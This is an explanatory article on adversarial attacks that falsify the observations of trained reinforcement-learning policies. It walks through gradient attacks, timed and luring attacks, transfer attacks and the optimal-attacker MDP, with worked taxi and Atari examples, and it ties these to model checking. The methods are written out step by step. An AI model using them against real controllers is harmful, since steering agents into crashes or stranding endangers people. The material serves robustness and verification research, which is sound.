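# Attacks on the observations of reinforcement learning policies, planned with model checking

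## Policies, false observations and probabilistic model checking

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, which today is usually a neural network. An observation attack falsifies the observation the network receives, without changing the network or the world. The network then picks an action that would suit the situation described by the false observation, and the agent carries out that action in its actual situation.

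The first attacks on the observations of deep reinforcement learning policies, in 2017, used the network's gradient to find a small but disruptive change. Researchers usually measured the damage as lost reward, which does not show how much more likely a particular accident has become over a whole run. Simulation can estimate that probability, while probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification for systems with random behaviour, computes it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) names noisy sensors, hardware degradation and randomised distributed protocols as the usual sources of the randomness. The method requires a finite model of the environment with every transition probability written down, and many environments have no such model.

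### A taxi with a small tank

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) attacked a policy that drives a taxi on a small grid. The taxi has to collect passengers and bring them to their destinations. Its tank holds ten units of fuel, the only gas station is at x = 1, y = 2, and a run ends when the taxi has finished two jobs or has no fuel left.

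A state is a list of whole numbers, called features, that captures everything that matters for what happens next. The taxi's features are its coordinates, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, and the number of completed jobs. The taxi has six actions: moving in each of the four compass directions, "pick up" and "drop". The reward is a penalty, which is zero for a successful drop and 21 for a pick-up. For any other step, it is 21 plus the distance in cells to the passenger or, with the passenger on board, to the destination. The penalty does not depend on fuel, so running out affects training only by ending the run.

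A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states S with one initial state s₀, a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function Tr. For a state s and an action a available there, Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Labels such as "empty" mark the states of interest. In the taxi example, the next state is random when a job is done, because the next passenger can appear at any of several fixed locations.

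A policy π determines which action the agent takes in each state of an MDP. The policies here are deterministic and memoryless, so π always assigns the same action π(s) to a state s. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is Tr(s, π(s), s′).

To build the chain, a program starts in s₀, queries the network for its action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none is left. The chain omits states that the policy never enters, which can make it much smaller than the MDP. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tool that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm, reports 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions for the taxi's MDP. The chain that one trained policy induces has 252 states and 507 transitions.

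A network can choose an action that is not available in the current state. The tool then takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. This convention is arbitrary, but it becomes part of the policy, so every probability computed for the policy depends on it.

### False observations

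Write δ(s) for the observation that the attacker passes to the policy when the true state is s. The policy acts on δ(s), while the environment moves on from s:

- without attack, the next state follows Tr(s, π(s), ·);
- under attack, the next state follows Tr(s, π(δ(s)), ·).

The transition function still uses the true state, so a false observation changes only the action. If the taxi's tank holds three units and the gauge shows four, the taxi still has three units, but the policy may go for the next passenger instead of turning towards the station. If π(δ(s)) equals π(s), the falsification has no effect in that state, however large it is.

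Without some limit the problem becomes trivial, since an attacker could show the policy anything at all. The usual limit is the attack bound ε, the most by which any single feature may change:

maxᵢ |δ(s)ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε

The taxi's features are integers, so ε is also an integer. The bound applies to each feature separately and does not restrict how many can change at once. With ten features and ε = 1, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to falsify a single state. The effect of the same ε also differs between features. A change of one unit is a tenth of a full tank, but it turns the on-board flag from 0 to 1, the largest possible change to that feature. A claim that a policy withstands attacks up to some ε therefore depends on how the features are scaled.

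Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the attack more generally, with a set B(s) of permitted false observations for each state s. They also point out that a fixed policy π and a fixed attacker δ together act as a single policy, which maps s to π(δ(s)), and much of the later work relies on this. An attacked taxi therefore has an induced Markov chain like any other taxi, and the same program can analyse both. This assumes that the attacker's falsification depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Zhang and colleagues left attackers with a memory to future work.

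The standard model of ordinary sensor noise, the partially observable MDP, gives each reading a fixed probability, whereas an attacker picks the permitted reading that does the most harm.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. An attack on actions distorts the command after the policy has chosen it. An attack on rewards falsifies the score during learning, so that the agent learns to pursue the wrong thing. Poisoning the training data also happens before deployment, and it can produce a policy that errs even when every observation is true. According to the survey, most attacks manipulate states and observations. An observation attack on a finished policy needs no access to the training.

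### Saying what should happen in a run

Lost reward is an imprecise measure of what an attacker wants. Gross and colleagues give the example of a taxi that never picks up its passenger and one that picks up the passenger but never arrives. Both failures sharply reduce the reward, but an attacker or a safety engineer may care about only one of them.

Temporal logic can express the difference between them. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, combines conditions on single states with operators that apply to a whole run. In the list below, φ and ψ stand for conditions on single states, such as "the tank is empty".

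- **Next**, X φ: φ holds in the state that follows immediately. X empty reads "one step from now the tank is empty".
- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that point. ¬empty U delivered reads "the passenger arrives, and the tank does not run dry on the way" (the sign ¬ means "not").
- **Eventually**, F φ: φ holds in some state of the run. F (empty ∧ pass) reads "at some point the taxi stands without fuel and with a passenger on board" (∧ means "and").
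- **Always**, G φ: φ holds in every state of the run. G ¬empty reads "the tank never runs dry".

The operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") can both be defined using U ("until"). F φ is the same as true U φ, because the condition "true" holds in every state. G φ holds on exactly those runs where F ¬φ fails, so the probability of G φ is one minus the probability of F ¬φ. Adding a deadline to an operator limits the number of steps it covers. For example, F≤100 collision means "a collision occurs within 100 steps".

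The PCTL property P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent reaches the goal without a collision on the way. The operator U ("until") fixes this order of events. A reward function that punishes collisions and rewards arrivals lets enough arrivals make up for a collision, which the PCTL property does not allow.

Often the probability itself is more interesting than a yes or no answer. To request it, one omits the threshold and writes P=?(φ), or just P(φ). If P(F goal) is 0.82, the policy meets a requirement of at least 0.8 but fails one of at least 0.9.

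### One equation per state

The probability of eventually reaching a target is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in it, where each path's probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. If the chain contains a loop, there are infinitely many such paths, so adding them one at a time would never finish, and model checkers solve a system of equations instead.

Take a drastically simplified taxi with three states: on the road and low on fuel (0), at the station (1), and empty (2). The numbers are invented. In the PRISM language, a common input format for model checkers, one line describes one action. It gives the action's name, the condition under which the action is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities:

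```
[to_station]   s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
[to_passenger] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);
```

The first line means that if the taxi is low on fuel and heads for the station, then after one step it is still on the road with probability 0.5, has arrived with probability 0.4, and has run out of fuel with probability 0.1. The run ends when the taxi arrives or runs out of fuel.

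Suppose the policy heads for the station. That leaves a three-state chain, and the property of interest is F empty. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of eventually running dry from each state. An empty taxi has already run dry, so x₂ = 1. From the station, where the run is over, the taxi can no longer run dry, so x₁ = 0. On the road, the probability is the average of the values one step later, each weighted by the chance of getting there:

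x₀ = 0.5·x₀ + 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ = 0.5·x₀ + 0.1

This gives x₀ = 0.2. The sum over paths agrees, since 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … also comes to 0.2.

The value x₁ = 0 does not follow from the averaging rule alone. A run that has ended in the station stays there, so the rule gives only x₁ = x₁, which any number satisfies. Model checkers therefore first search the graph for every state from which no path leads to the target, and set the value of each to zero. The equations then have exactly one solution. A chain with a million states gives a million such equations, most of them short because few states have many successors.

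Now the attacker raises the fuel reading by one unit without changing the tank, the roads or the network. If the policy then heads for the passenger, the second PRISM line replaces the first, the equation becomes x₀ = 0.5·x₀ + 0.3, and the probability of running out of fuel rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Storm normally solves the equations by numerical iteration and stops at a set precision, by default 10⁻⁶, so the results that people call exact are usually approximate. Volk and colleagues show the effect of a looser precision with a children's game in which the players try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With the precision set to 0.1, Storm returned a winning probability of 0.58, while the correct value is 0.63.

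A more serious limitation is that the result holds only for the model. If the transition probabilities don't match the real roads, the result may be wrong for those roads, however precisely it is calculated. Simulation in the same model has this limitation too, and it adds sampling error, which matters most for rare events. An accident that happens once in 10,000 runs will probably not occur in 1,000 simulated runs, but solving the equations takes it into account.

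### When choices remain open

A model checker can also analyse an MDP in which nobody has fixed the policy. There is then no single probability of running dry, because it depends on how the taxi drives. Two numbers are still well defined. Pmax(F empty) is the highest probability that any policy attains, and Pmin(F empty) the lowest. In the equations, the value of a state becomes the maximum (or minimum) over its available actions. For the simplified taxi with both actions open:

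x₀ = max(0.5·x₀ + 0.1, 0.5·x₀ + 0.3)

The larger branch gives Pmax = 0.6, and the smaller one gives Pmin = 0.2. One could try both policies here, but two actions in each of 50 states give 2⁵⁰ policies, about a quadrillion, which is too many to try. One can instead write the problem as a linear program, that is, an optimisation with linear constraints, and solve it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes. The same paper cites the classical result that memoryless deterministic policies suffice to attain the optimum. If the property has a deadline, as in F≤100 collision, an optimal policy may need to keep count of the steps, because the best choice in a state can depend on how many of the 100 remain.

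Along with the optimal value, the model checker can return a policy that attains it. That policy is optimal for one property and may be mediocre for others. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues took the policy with the highest probability of winning and found that it harvests all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, against 0.91 for a policy chosen for that goal. The gap is sizeable given that the players' only decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket.

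Pmin and Pmax also give a scale on which to judge a trained network. For a policy that schedules repairs on three bridges, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a later application of the tool, found a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over the planning period of 20 years. The minimum over all policies was zero, so the whole 3.5% comes from the network's decisions and none of it is unavoidable bad luck. (The deterioration rates were artificial, and the absolute figure applies to no real bridge.)

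The calculation is the same whoever makes the open choices. If the taxi makes them, Pmin(F empty) is the lowest probability of running empty that it can achieve. If an attacker controls them by choosing what the policy observes, Pmax(F empty) is the highest probability of running empty that the attacker can cause.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows the network's weights can run the network on any observation and compute how its output responds to a small change in each feature. This is enough for a gradient attack, which finds falsifications that change the action. However, the attacker cannot use it to determine where the new action leads ten steps later, which is often what he most wants to know.

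An attacker who knows the environment's model can build the induced chain under a planned attack and compute the probability of the event he wants before he touches the real system. He needs to know which actions the policy chooses in the states that the chain reaches, but he can learn this by querying the policy, without access to its weights. Gross and colleagues assume an attacker who has both the weights and the MDP. They add that only the gradient step of their method uses the weights, and that another attack could replace this step.

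An attacker without access to the target policy can plan the attack using a substitute. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the attacker interacts with the undisturbed environment and trains a policy to stand in for the target. The substitute may even come from a different learning algorithm. The evidence that Wu and colleagues collect suggests that falsifications designed for one network often fool another. Attacks built against one common type of agent kept much of their effect on others, although some had to falsify observations more often.

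The literature calls the first kind of attacker "white-box" and the last "black-box", but these terms blur the distinction that matters most here, between knowing the policy's weights and knowing its environment. The 2026 paper, for instance, counts information about both as white-box knowledge. Someone can steal the file that holds the weights, but a correct transition model of a city's traffic may not exist anywhere. The developer is the person most likely to have both, having trained the network and perhaps written the model to train it in, and can try the attack before anyone else does.

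## 2017 to 2019: attacks that follow the gradient

The first gradient attacks on policies reused a method from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues had found that even the best image classifiers of the time misclassified some pictures, now called adversarial examples, that differed only slightly from ones they classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to produce such examples, though some had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose a linear model has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the output shifts by εmn. In a picture with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

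Their simplest demonstration used a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

A policy that plays a video game from the screen is the same kind of network as an image classifier. It takes in an image and picks one of a few possible answers. However, a classifier's training images come with correct labels, and nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent which action is correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the policy's own preferred action as the label. It assumes that the policy plays well, so any other action is probably worse.

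### One step along the gradient

Suppose the network gives each action a probability, and let a* be the action with the highest probability in state s. The loss is

J(θ, s, a*) = −log π(a* | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights. It is close to zero when the network is confident in a* and grows as that confidence falls. Training changes the weights to lower a loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the features to raise it.

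Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to feature i. For a small change η in the features, the loss grows by roughly

η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

The attack bound limits each ηᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. Where the slope is positive he adds ε, and where it is negative he subtracts ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

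δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a*))

The method is fast because a single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The formula uses only their signs, so a feature that barely affects the loss changes by the same amount as one that dominates it.

Take a taxi policy that looks at only two features, the fuel level f and the distance d to the next passenger, and chooses between heading for the passenger and heading for the station. The weights are invented. The policy computes a score

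u = 0.8·f − 0.4·d − 1.2

and gives "passenger" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). It heads for the passenger if u is positive. With three units of fuel and a passenger four cells away, u is −0.4, so it heads for the station. An attack with ε = 1 then runs as follows:

1. The label is "station", which has a probability of 0.60. The loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51.
2. The slope of the loss is the probability of the other action, 0.40, times the feature's weight. That makes +0.32 for fuel and −0.16 for distance.
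3. The signs are plus and minus, so the false observation shows four units of fuel and a distance of three cells.
4. The score becomes 3.2 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The probability of "station" drops to 0.31, and the taxi heads for the passenger with three units in the tank.

The false fuel reading alone would have been enough, since it raises the score to 0.4. FGSM also falsifies the distance because it changes every feature whose slope is not zero by the full allowance.

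No other falsification within the bound raises this policy's score further. As Goodfellow and colleagues note, FGSM is exact for a linear model of this kind. In a deep network, the slopes change along the way, so a full step in the direction that looked best at the start can miss the best falsification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal, and describes a refinement that finds better falsifications by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one. FGSM tries only one of the falsifications within the bound, so a failed FGSM step does not prove that a state is safe.

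A DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the total future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The chosen action therefore has probability 1, and the slope of that probability is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable slope, Huang and colleagues converted the estimates into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher estimates higher probabilities. They used these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the policy they attacked still played deterministically.

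### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN, TRPO and A3C. The TRPO and A3C networks output action probabilities directly. The input was the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 features. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten runs.

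With ε = 0.001, FGSM cut the score by half or more in many of these combinations. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the falsified screens look the same as the true ones once they are saved as images. An 8-bit camera would also round away most of a falsification this small, so the attacker has to write directly into the numbers that the network receives.

The authors also varied what the attacker may spend. They compared three limits, with the same ε and n features:

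- **Largest change** (the ℓ∞ norm): no feature moves by more than ε. This is the usual attack bound, and the solution is the FGSM formula above.
- **Euclidean length** (the ℓ2 norm): the change as a whole has a length of at most ε√n, and each feature moves in proportion to its slope.
- **Sum of changes** (the ℓ1 norm): all changes together add up to at most εn. The attacker spends this sum on the pixels with the steepest slopes and changes each as far as it will go.

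The limit on the sum allowed the most damage. At ε = 0.001 this limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A person watching the screen could notice the false ball, and its pixels change by many times ε, the most that the limit on any single feature allows. The three attacks have equal budgets only in the sense that changing every pixel by ε would use up each budget.

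DQN policies lost more performance than the other two kinds, especially under the ordinary FGSM attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison uses few policies, and for some combinations of game and training algorithm, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy was good enough to include.

### Policies whose weights the attacker lacks

Huang and colleagues also computed the gradients on a substitute policy and used the resulting falsified observations against the real target. In one experiment, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and network architecture but not its random initial weights. In a harder one, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. In both, the attacker could train in the same environment as the target.

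The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim. Falsifications computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the victim itself, and those from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. But even these lowered the score considerably in most games, particularly at larger ε. The attack that changes a few pixels a lot stayed almost as effective for most games and algorithms. Perhaps this is because a false ball can fool any policy that has learned to play Pong, whereas the effect of many tiny changes depends more on the details of one network.

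A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had reported in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that more than 70% of the falsifications they made for one Pong network also affected a second. Their case was easier because the two networks had similar architectures and learned from the same recorded games.

Keeping the weights secret therefore gave limited protection, at least where the attacker could obtain the game.

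### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues falsified every screen. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, looked for a way to attack less often. They tested only Pong, with an A3C policy that saw screens of 42 by 42 pixels. They first checked that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and had to reach about 0.05 before the policy played badly, whereas FGSM needed only 0.001. The effects of random changes on the network's output largely cancel out, while FGSM chooses changes whose effects add up.

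They then falsified only every tenth screen, which was not very effective. When they instead computed a new falsification every tenth screen and reused it on the next nine, the attack worked as well as the full one. Successive screens in Pong are evidently similar enough for the same falsification to keep working, so the attacker can skip nine tenths of the computation but still has to alter every screen.

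To interfere less, Kos and Song used the value function, which an A3C network learns along with the policy. It estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. They attacked only when the value of the true screen exceeded 1.4, which in Pong tends to mean that the agent is about to score. This was much more effective than attacking every tenth screen, and the gain came from the timing, since the two attacks falsified about 120 and 125 screens per game.

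Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, posed the timing question as an optimisation problem. In a game of L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to choose which steps to attack, and the attacker wants the choice that leaves the agent with the least reward without exceeding a fixed number of attacks. The authors considered this too hard to solve and replaced it with a rule of thumb. At each step the attacker computes

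c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

which is the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions, and attacks if the gap exceeds a threshold. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, all actions are about equally good and the gap is small. When it is about to pass the paddle, the policy strongly prefers one direction, and a single false screen can cost the point.

This strategically timed attack also targeted a specific wrong action. FGSM only lowers the network's confidence in its preferred action, and when there are several others, any of them may replace it. Lin and colleagues instead used Carlini and Wagner's slower search to push the policy towards its least preferred action. Later the same year, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented a loss function that maximises the probability of the worst action according to the agent's own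 learned estimates. The loss of Huang and colleagues does not guarantee this.

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on A3C and DQN policies for five Atari games: Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, it did as much damage as an attack on every step while falsifying observations at only 25% of steps. DQN policies were again more vulnerable in most games, though not in Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C usually plays these games better, but a comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence for that.

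A high output from the value function means that reward is near, even if no action could now lose it, whereas a large preference gap means that, by the network's estimate, the next choice of action matters. Both are learned in training, so they are only as good a guide as the agent's reward. The taxi's penalty ignores fuel, so its policy may rate two roads almost equally even when one of them will leave the taxi stranded. A rule based on the gap would then skip the best opportunity to attack.

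### Luring the agent to a chosen state

In Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, the attacker chooses a state in advance and tries to bring the agent there within H steps. Their example is a self-driving car steered into a particular obstacle. The method is an early precedent for attacks that aim at an outcome, whatever happens to the reward.

For this the attacker needs to know where actions lead. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction network on recorded play. Given the current screen and a sequence of actions, it predicts the screen at the end of the sequence. The attack then repeats a short cycle:

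1. Draw 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predict where each one ends.
2. Keep the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and draw new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, take the best sequence as the plan.
3. Falsify the current screen so that the policy takes the first action of the plan.
4. Let the environment respond, and plan again from the new screen.

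The first two steps plan as if the attacker could make the agent take any action. The third step shows whether a small falsification can provoke the planned one. Because this can fail, the attack replans at every time step, starting from wherever the agent has ended up.

To avoid picking convenient targets, they saved the game at ten points spread over its length, played H random actions from each, and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and let the attacker try to bring the agent to that screen. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to about 40 steps away. They attribute its worse results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to the games' random enemies, which made the video predictions less accurate.

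That weakness has to do with their network, which, unlike a Markov decision process, predicts a single future for each sequence of actions. In a game with random enemies, no single prediction is correct, and a plan built on one can fail by chance. The attacker also couldn't tell beforehand how likely a plan was to succeed. The 70% is a frequency counted over the trials.

The targets were also rather mild. Each was a screen that the game could reach in exactly H steps, and an attack succeeded if the final screen was close to the target pixel by pixel. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so two screens can be close by this measure even if the agent has lost the point in only one of them. An attacker who wants a collision usually doesn't care what the rest of the screen looks like, so any of a large set of states will do. The experiments showed that an attacker can steer a policy over dozens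 of steps, but they did not measure how likely an attacker is to cause a given accident.

Behzadan and Munir had found another way to look ahead, in an attack on a Pong agent during training. They first trained their own network to lose by reversing the score. At each step, they altered the learner's screen to steer it towards the action this network chose. The learner's results fell quickly and it kept losing. Because the losing network had learned from the consequences of its actions, its choices took later steps into account, unlike the gradients of the learner's network.

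In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) applied the idea of a hostile reward to policies that were already trained. They trained a second network to falsify the victim's observations so that, over time, the victim pursued a reward the attacker had chosen. The attacker no longer had to specify a target screen, but had to express the goal as a reward.

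### What the slopes leave out

FGSM computes a false observation that makes the policy's current choice less likely. Its formula does not include the environment's transition function, so it cannot distinguish a harmless mistake from a fatal one. A taxi that turns the wrong way can turn round using two units of fuel if its tank is full, but it will be stranded if it has only one unit to spare. Adding a rule for when to attack helps only if the rule can distinguish these cases, and the 2017 rules relied on the agent's own estimates to do so.

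Attacking in more states does not necessarily do more damage. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) constructed a small grid world in which the paths to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who pushes the policy away from its preferred action in every state also does so in that cell, which keeps the agent from the worst outcome. The attacker would do more damage by leaving the policy alone in that cell and attacking later.

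Choosing when to attack does not fully solve the problem either. In each state, such an attacker can only leave the policy alone or apply his standard perturbation, and he may need an action that neither option produces. Qiaoben and colleagues give a second grid world in which this happens. Their two examples prove that such environments exist but don't show how common they are. The losses in the Atari games show that a short-sighted attack can do great harm. However, it is an inadequate test of safety, because a policy that survives it may still fail against an attacker who plans. Research from 2020 onwards therefore treated the search for the strongest attacker as a decision problem.

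In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues trace observation attacks to the weaknesses of image classifiers and remark that most existing methods provoke a poor action at each step, which may not reduce the total reward effectively. Other methods still use FGSM as a component because it takes little computation. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, criticises gradient attacks for considering only the current time step, but suggests using FGSM to generate training examples for an attacker that looks further ahead.

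## 2020 to 2022: finding the strongest attacker as a decision problem

In every state, an attacker who falsifies observations chooses which false state to show the policy. The result depends partly on chance and affects what he can do later, and Markov decision processes (MDPs) describe decisions of this kind. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the strongest attacker against a policy that has finished training amounts to finding the best policy in another MDP. An attacker can therefore use the same reinforcement learning methods that train policies for taxis and walking robots.

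### The attacker's own MDP

Zhang and colleagues call their model a state-adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of permitted false observations for each state s. An attack bound ε can define this set, or the set can contain, for example, the cells next to the agent's true position on a grid.

The model also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, which keeps the total finite however long a run lasts.

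Suppose the true state is s and the attacker shows ŝ. The policy takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment then moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, a, s′). Summing over the actions gives the probability that showing ŝ leads to s′:

Tr′(s, ŝ, s′) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Tr(s, a, s′)

Both factors on the right are fixed before the attack begins and do not depend on earlier steps. Tr′ is therefore an ordinary transition function in which false states take the place of actions, and the policy is part of the attacker's environment.

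His reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. For a deterministic policy this is R′(s, ŝ, s′) = −R(s, π(ŝ), s′). If the policy chooses at random, several actions may lead from s to the same s′ with different rewards. R′ is then the average over these actions, each weighted by its probability given that s′ came about:

R′(s, ŝ, s′) = −[Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Tr(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′)] / Tr′(s, ŝ, s′)

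The attacker must also be kept within B(s). In the proof, the attacker may show any state, but a false state outside B(s) carries a penalty too large to recover. A program can instead exclude these choices.

The result is a complete MDP, and its optimal policy is the strongest attacker on π. This MDP is often smaller than the number of possible falsifications suggests, because false states that lead to the same action have the same effect. With ε = 1, the attacker can falsify the taxi's state in up to 59,049 ways, but the taxi has only six actions. If the taxi's policy is deterministic, the attacker therefore has at most six different options in any state.

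### Why one falsification per state is enough

Let W(s) be the discounted reward that the policy still collects from state s onwards under the strongest attack. It satisfies one equation per state:

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·W(s′)]

To solve these equations, one starts with any guess for W, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. The right-hand side multiplies the guess by γ, so if two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their results differ by at most γd after one round. Because γ is less than 1, this difference shrinks toward zero over many rounds, and the procedure converges to the same solution from any starting guess.

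The solution also shows that if B(s) is finite, there is always an optimal attacker that is deterministic and memoryless. At least one false state attains the minimum, and an attacker who always shows that one limits the policy's value to W(s) in every state s. Choosing at random between several false states would give a weighted average of their values, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Remembering earlier states would not help either, since what happens next depends only on s and ŝ.

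The argument applies only when the policy is itself memoryless. If the network keeps a memory of earlier observations, the attacker's state has to include that memory. With continuous features, B(s) is infinite, and a minimum may not exist without further conditions.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the equations with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to move on from state 1 and then stay in state 2 forever. With γ = 0.99, its discounted reward is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

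Now the attacker may show any of the three states. Against this policy, his equations are

W(1) = min(1 + 0.99·W(2), 0.99·W(1))

W(2) = min(1 + 0.99·W(2), 0.99·W(3))

W(3) = min(1 + 0.99·W(3), 0.99·W(1))

In each line, the first entry is the value if the policy acts correctly and the second is the value if it makes the mistake. The solution is zero in all three states. An agent in state 1 sees state 2, stays in state 1 forever, and earns no reward.

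A policy that tosses a coin in every state collects only 50, but it also collects 50 under attack because it ignores its observations. A policy that always stays collects 100 from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1. No policy without memory is best from every starting state. To collect 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay when it observes either of them. It must also always stay when it observes state 1, because the attacker can show it state 1 while it is in state 2. The defender may therefore have no optimal strategy, although the attacker always has one.

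The same authors also derived a limit on the damage that requires no search for an attack. Let D be the largest change, over all states and permitted falsifications, in the probability of any set of actions. Let r be the largest reward or penalty for a single step. No attacker can then lower the value of any state by more than

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · r · D

For γ = 0.99 the limit is 19,802·r·D. The total reward lies between −100r and 100r, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200r, and the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy D is either 0 or 1, so the limit is useless if even one action can change. It was mainly used in training, as the reason for penalising policies whose action probabilities vary a lot within B(s). Policies trained this way with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm) are called SA-PPO.

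### Two heuristics for walking robots

A simulated walking robot has too many states to list, because its observations consist of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds. For such environments, Zhang and colleagues proposed two heuristics in 2020 instead of solving the attacker's MDP.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most. Like FGSM, it does not account for the new action's consequences. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack partly accounts for them. The attacker first watches the policy run and trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The attacker then uses gradients to find an observation that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q. Sarsa is a standard method for learning such estimates, and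 "robust" refers to an extra training term that keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

RS did much more damage than two other attacks to a PPO policy for a two-legged robot called Walker2d. The policy earned 4,620 points per run without attack. An older attack, guided by the value function from training, lowered this only to 4,589, so the policy would have seemed almost immune by that test. MAD lowered it to 4,469, and RS lowered it to 914.

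RS still plans only one falsification ahead. Q describes a future in which the policy receives true observations from the next step on, but the attacker intends to keep falsifying them. The attacker therefore undervalues states that are harmless in themselves but offer good opportunities for the next attack.

### Learning the strongest attacker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker on its own MDP. They began with a grid world small enough to solve without a neural network. The agent earns 1 point at the target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap, and the attacker may show it any of the four cells next to its true position. The agent reaches the target when it isn't attacked, but under the optimal attack it repeatedly enters a trap and never gets there.

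The paper gives the agent's total reward in this case as minus infinity, which is correct only without discounting. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.9, the total cannot fall below −10.

The agent in this example had a table with the best action for every cell, so the attack did not exploit any flaw in a neural network. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two weaknesses. A network's output may change erratically when its input changes slightly, and the policy itself may also be fragile because it takes very different actions in neighbouring states. Smoothing the network helps mainly with the first weakness.

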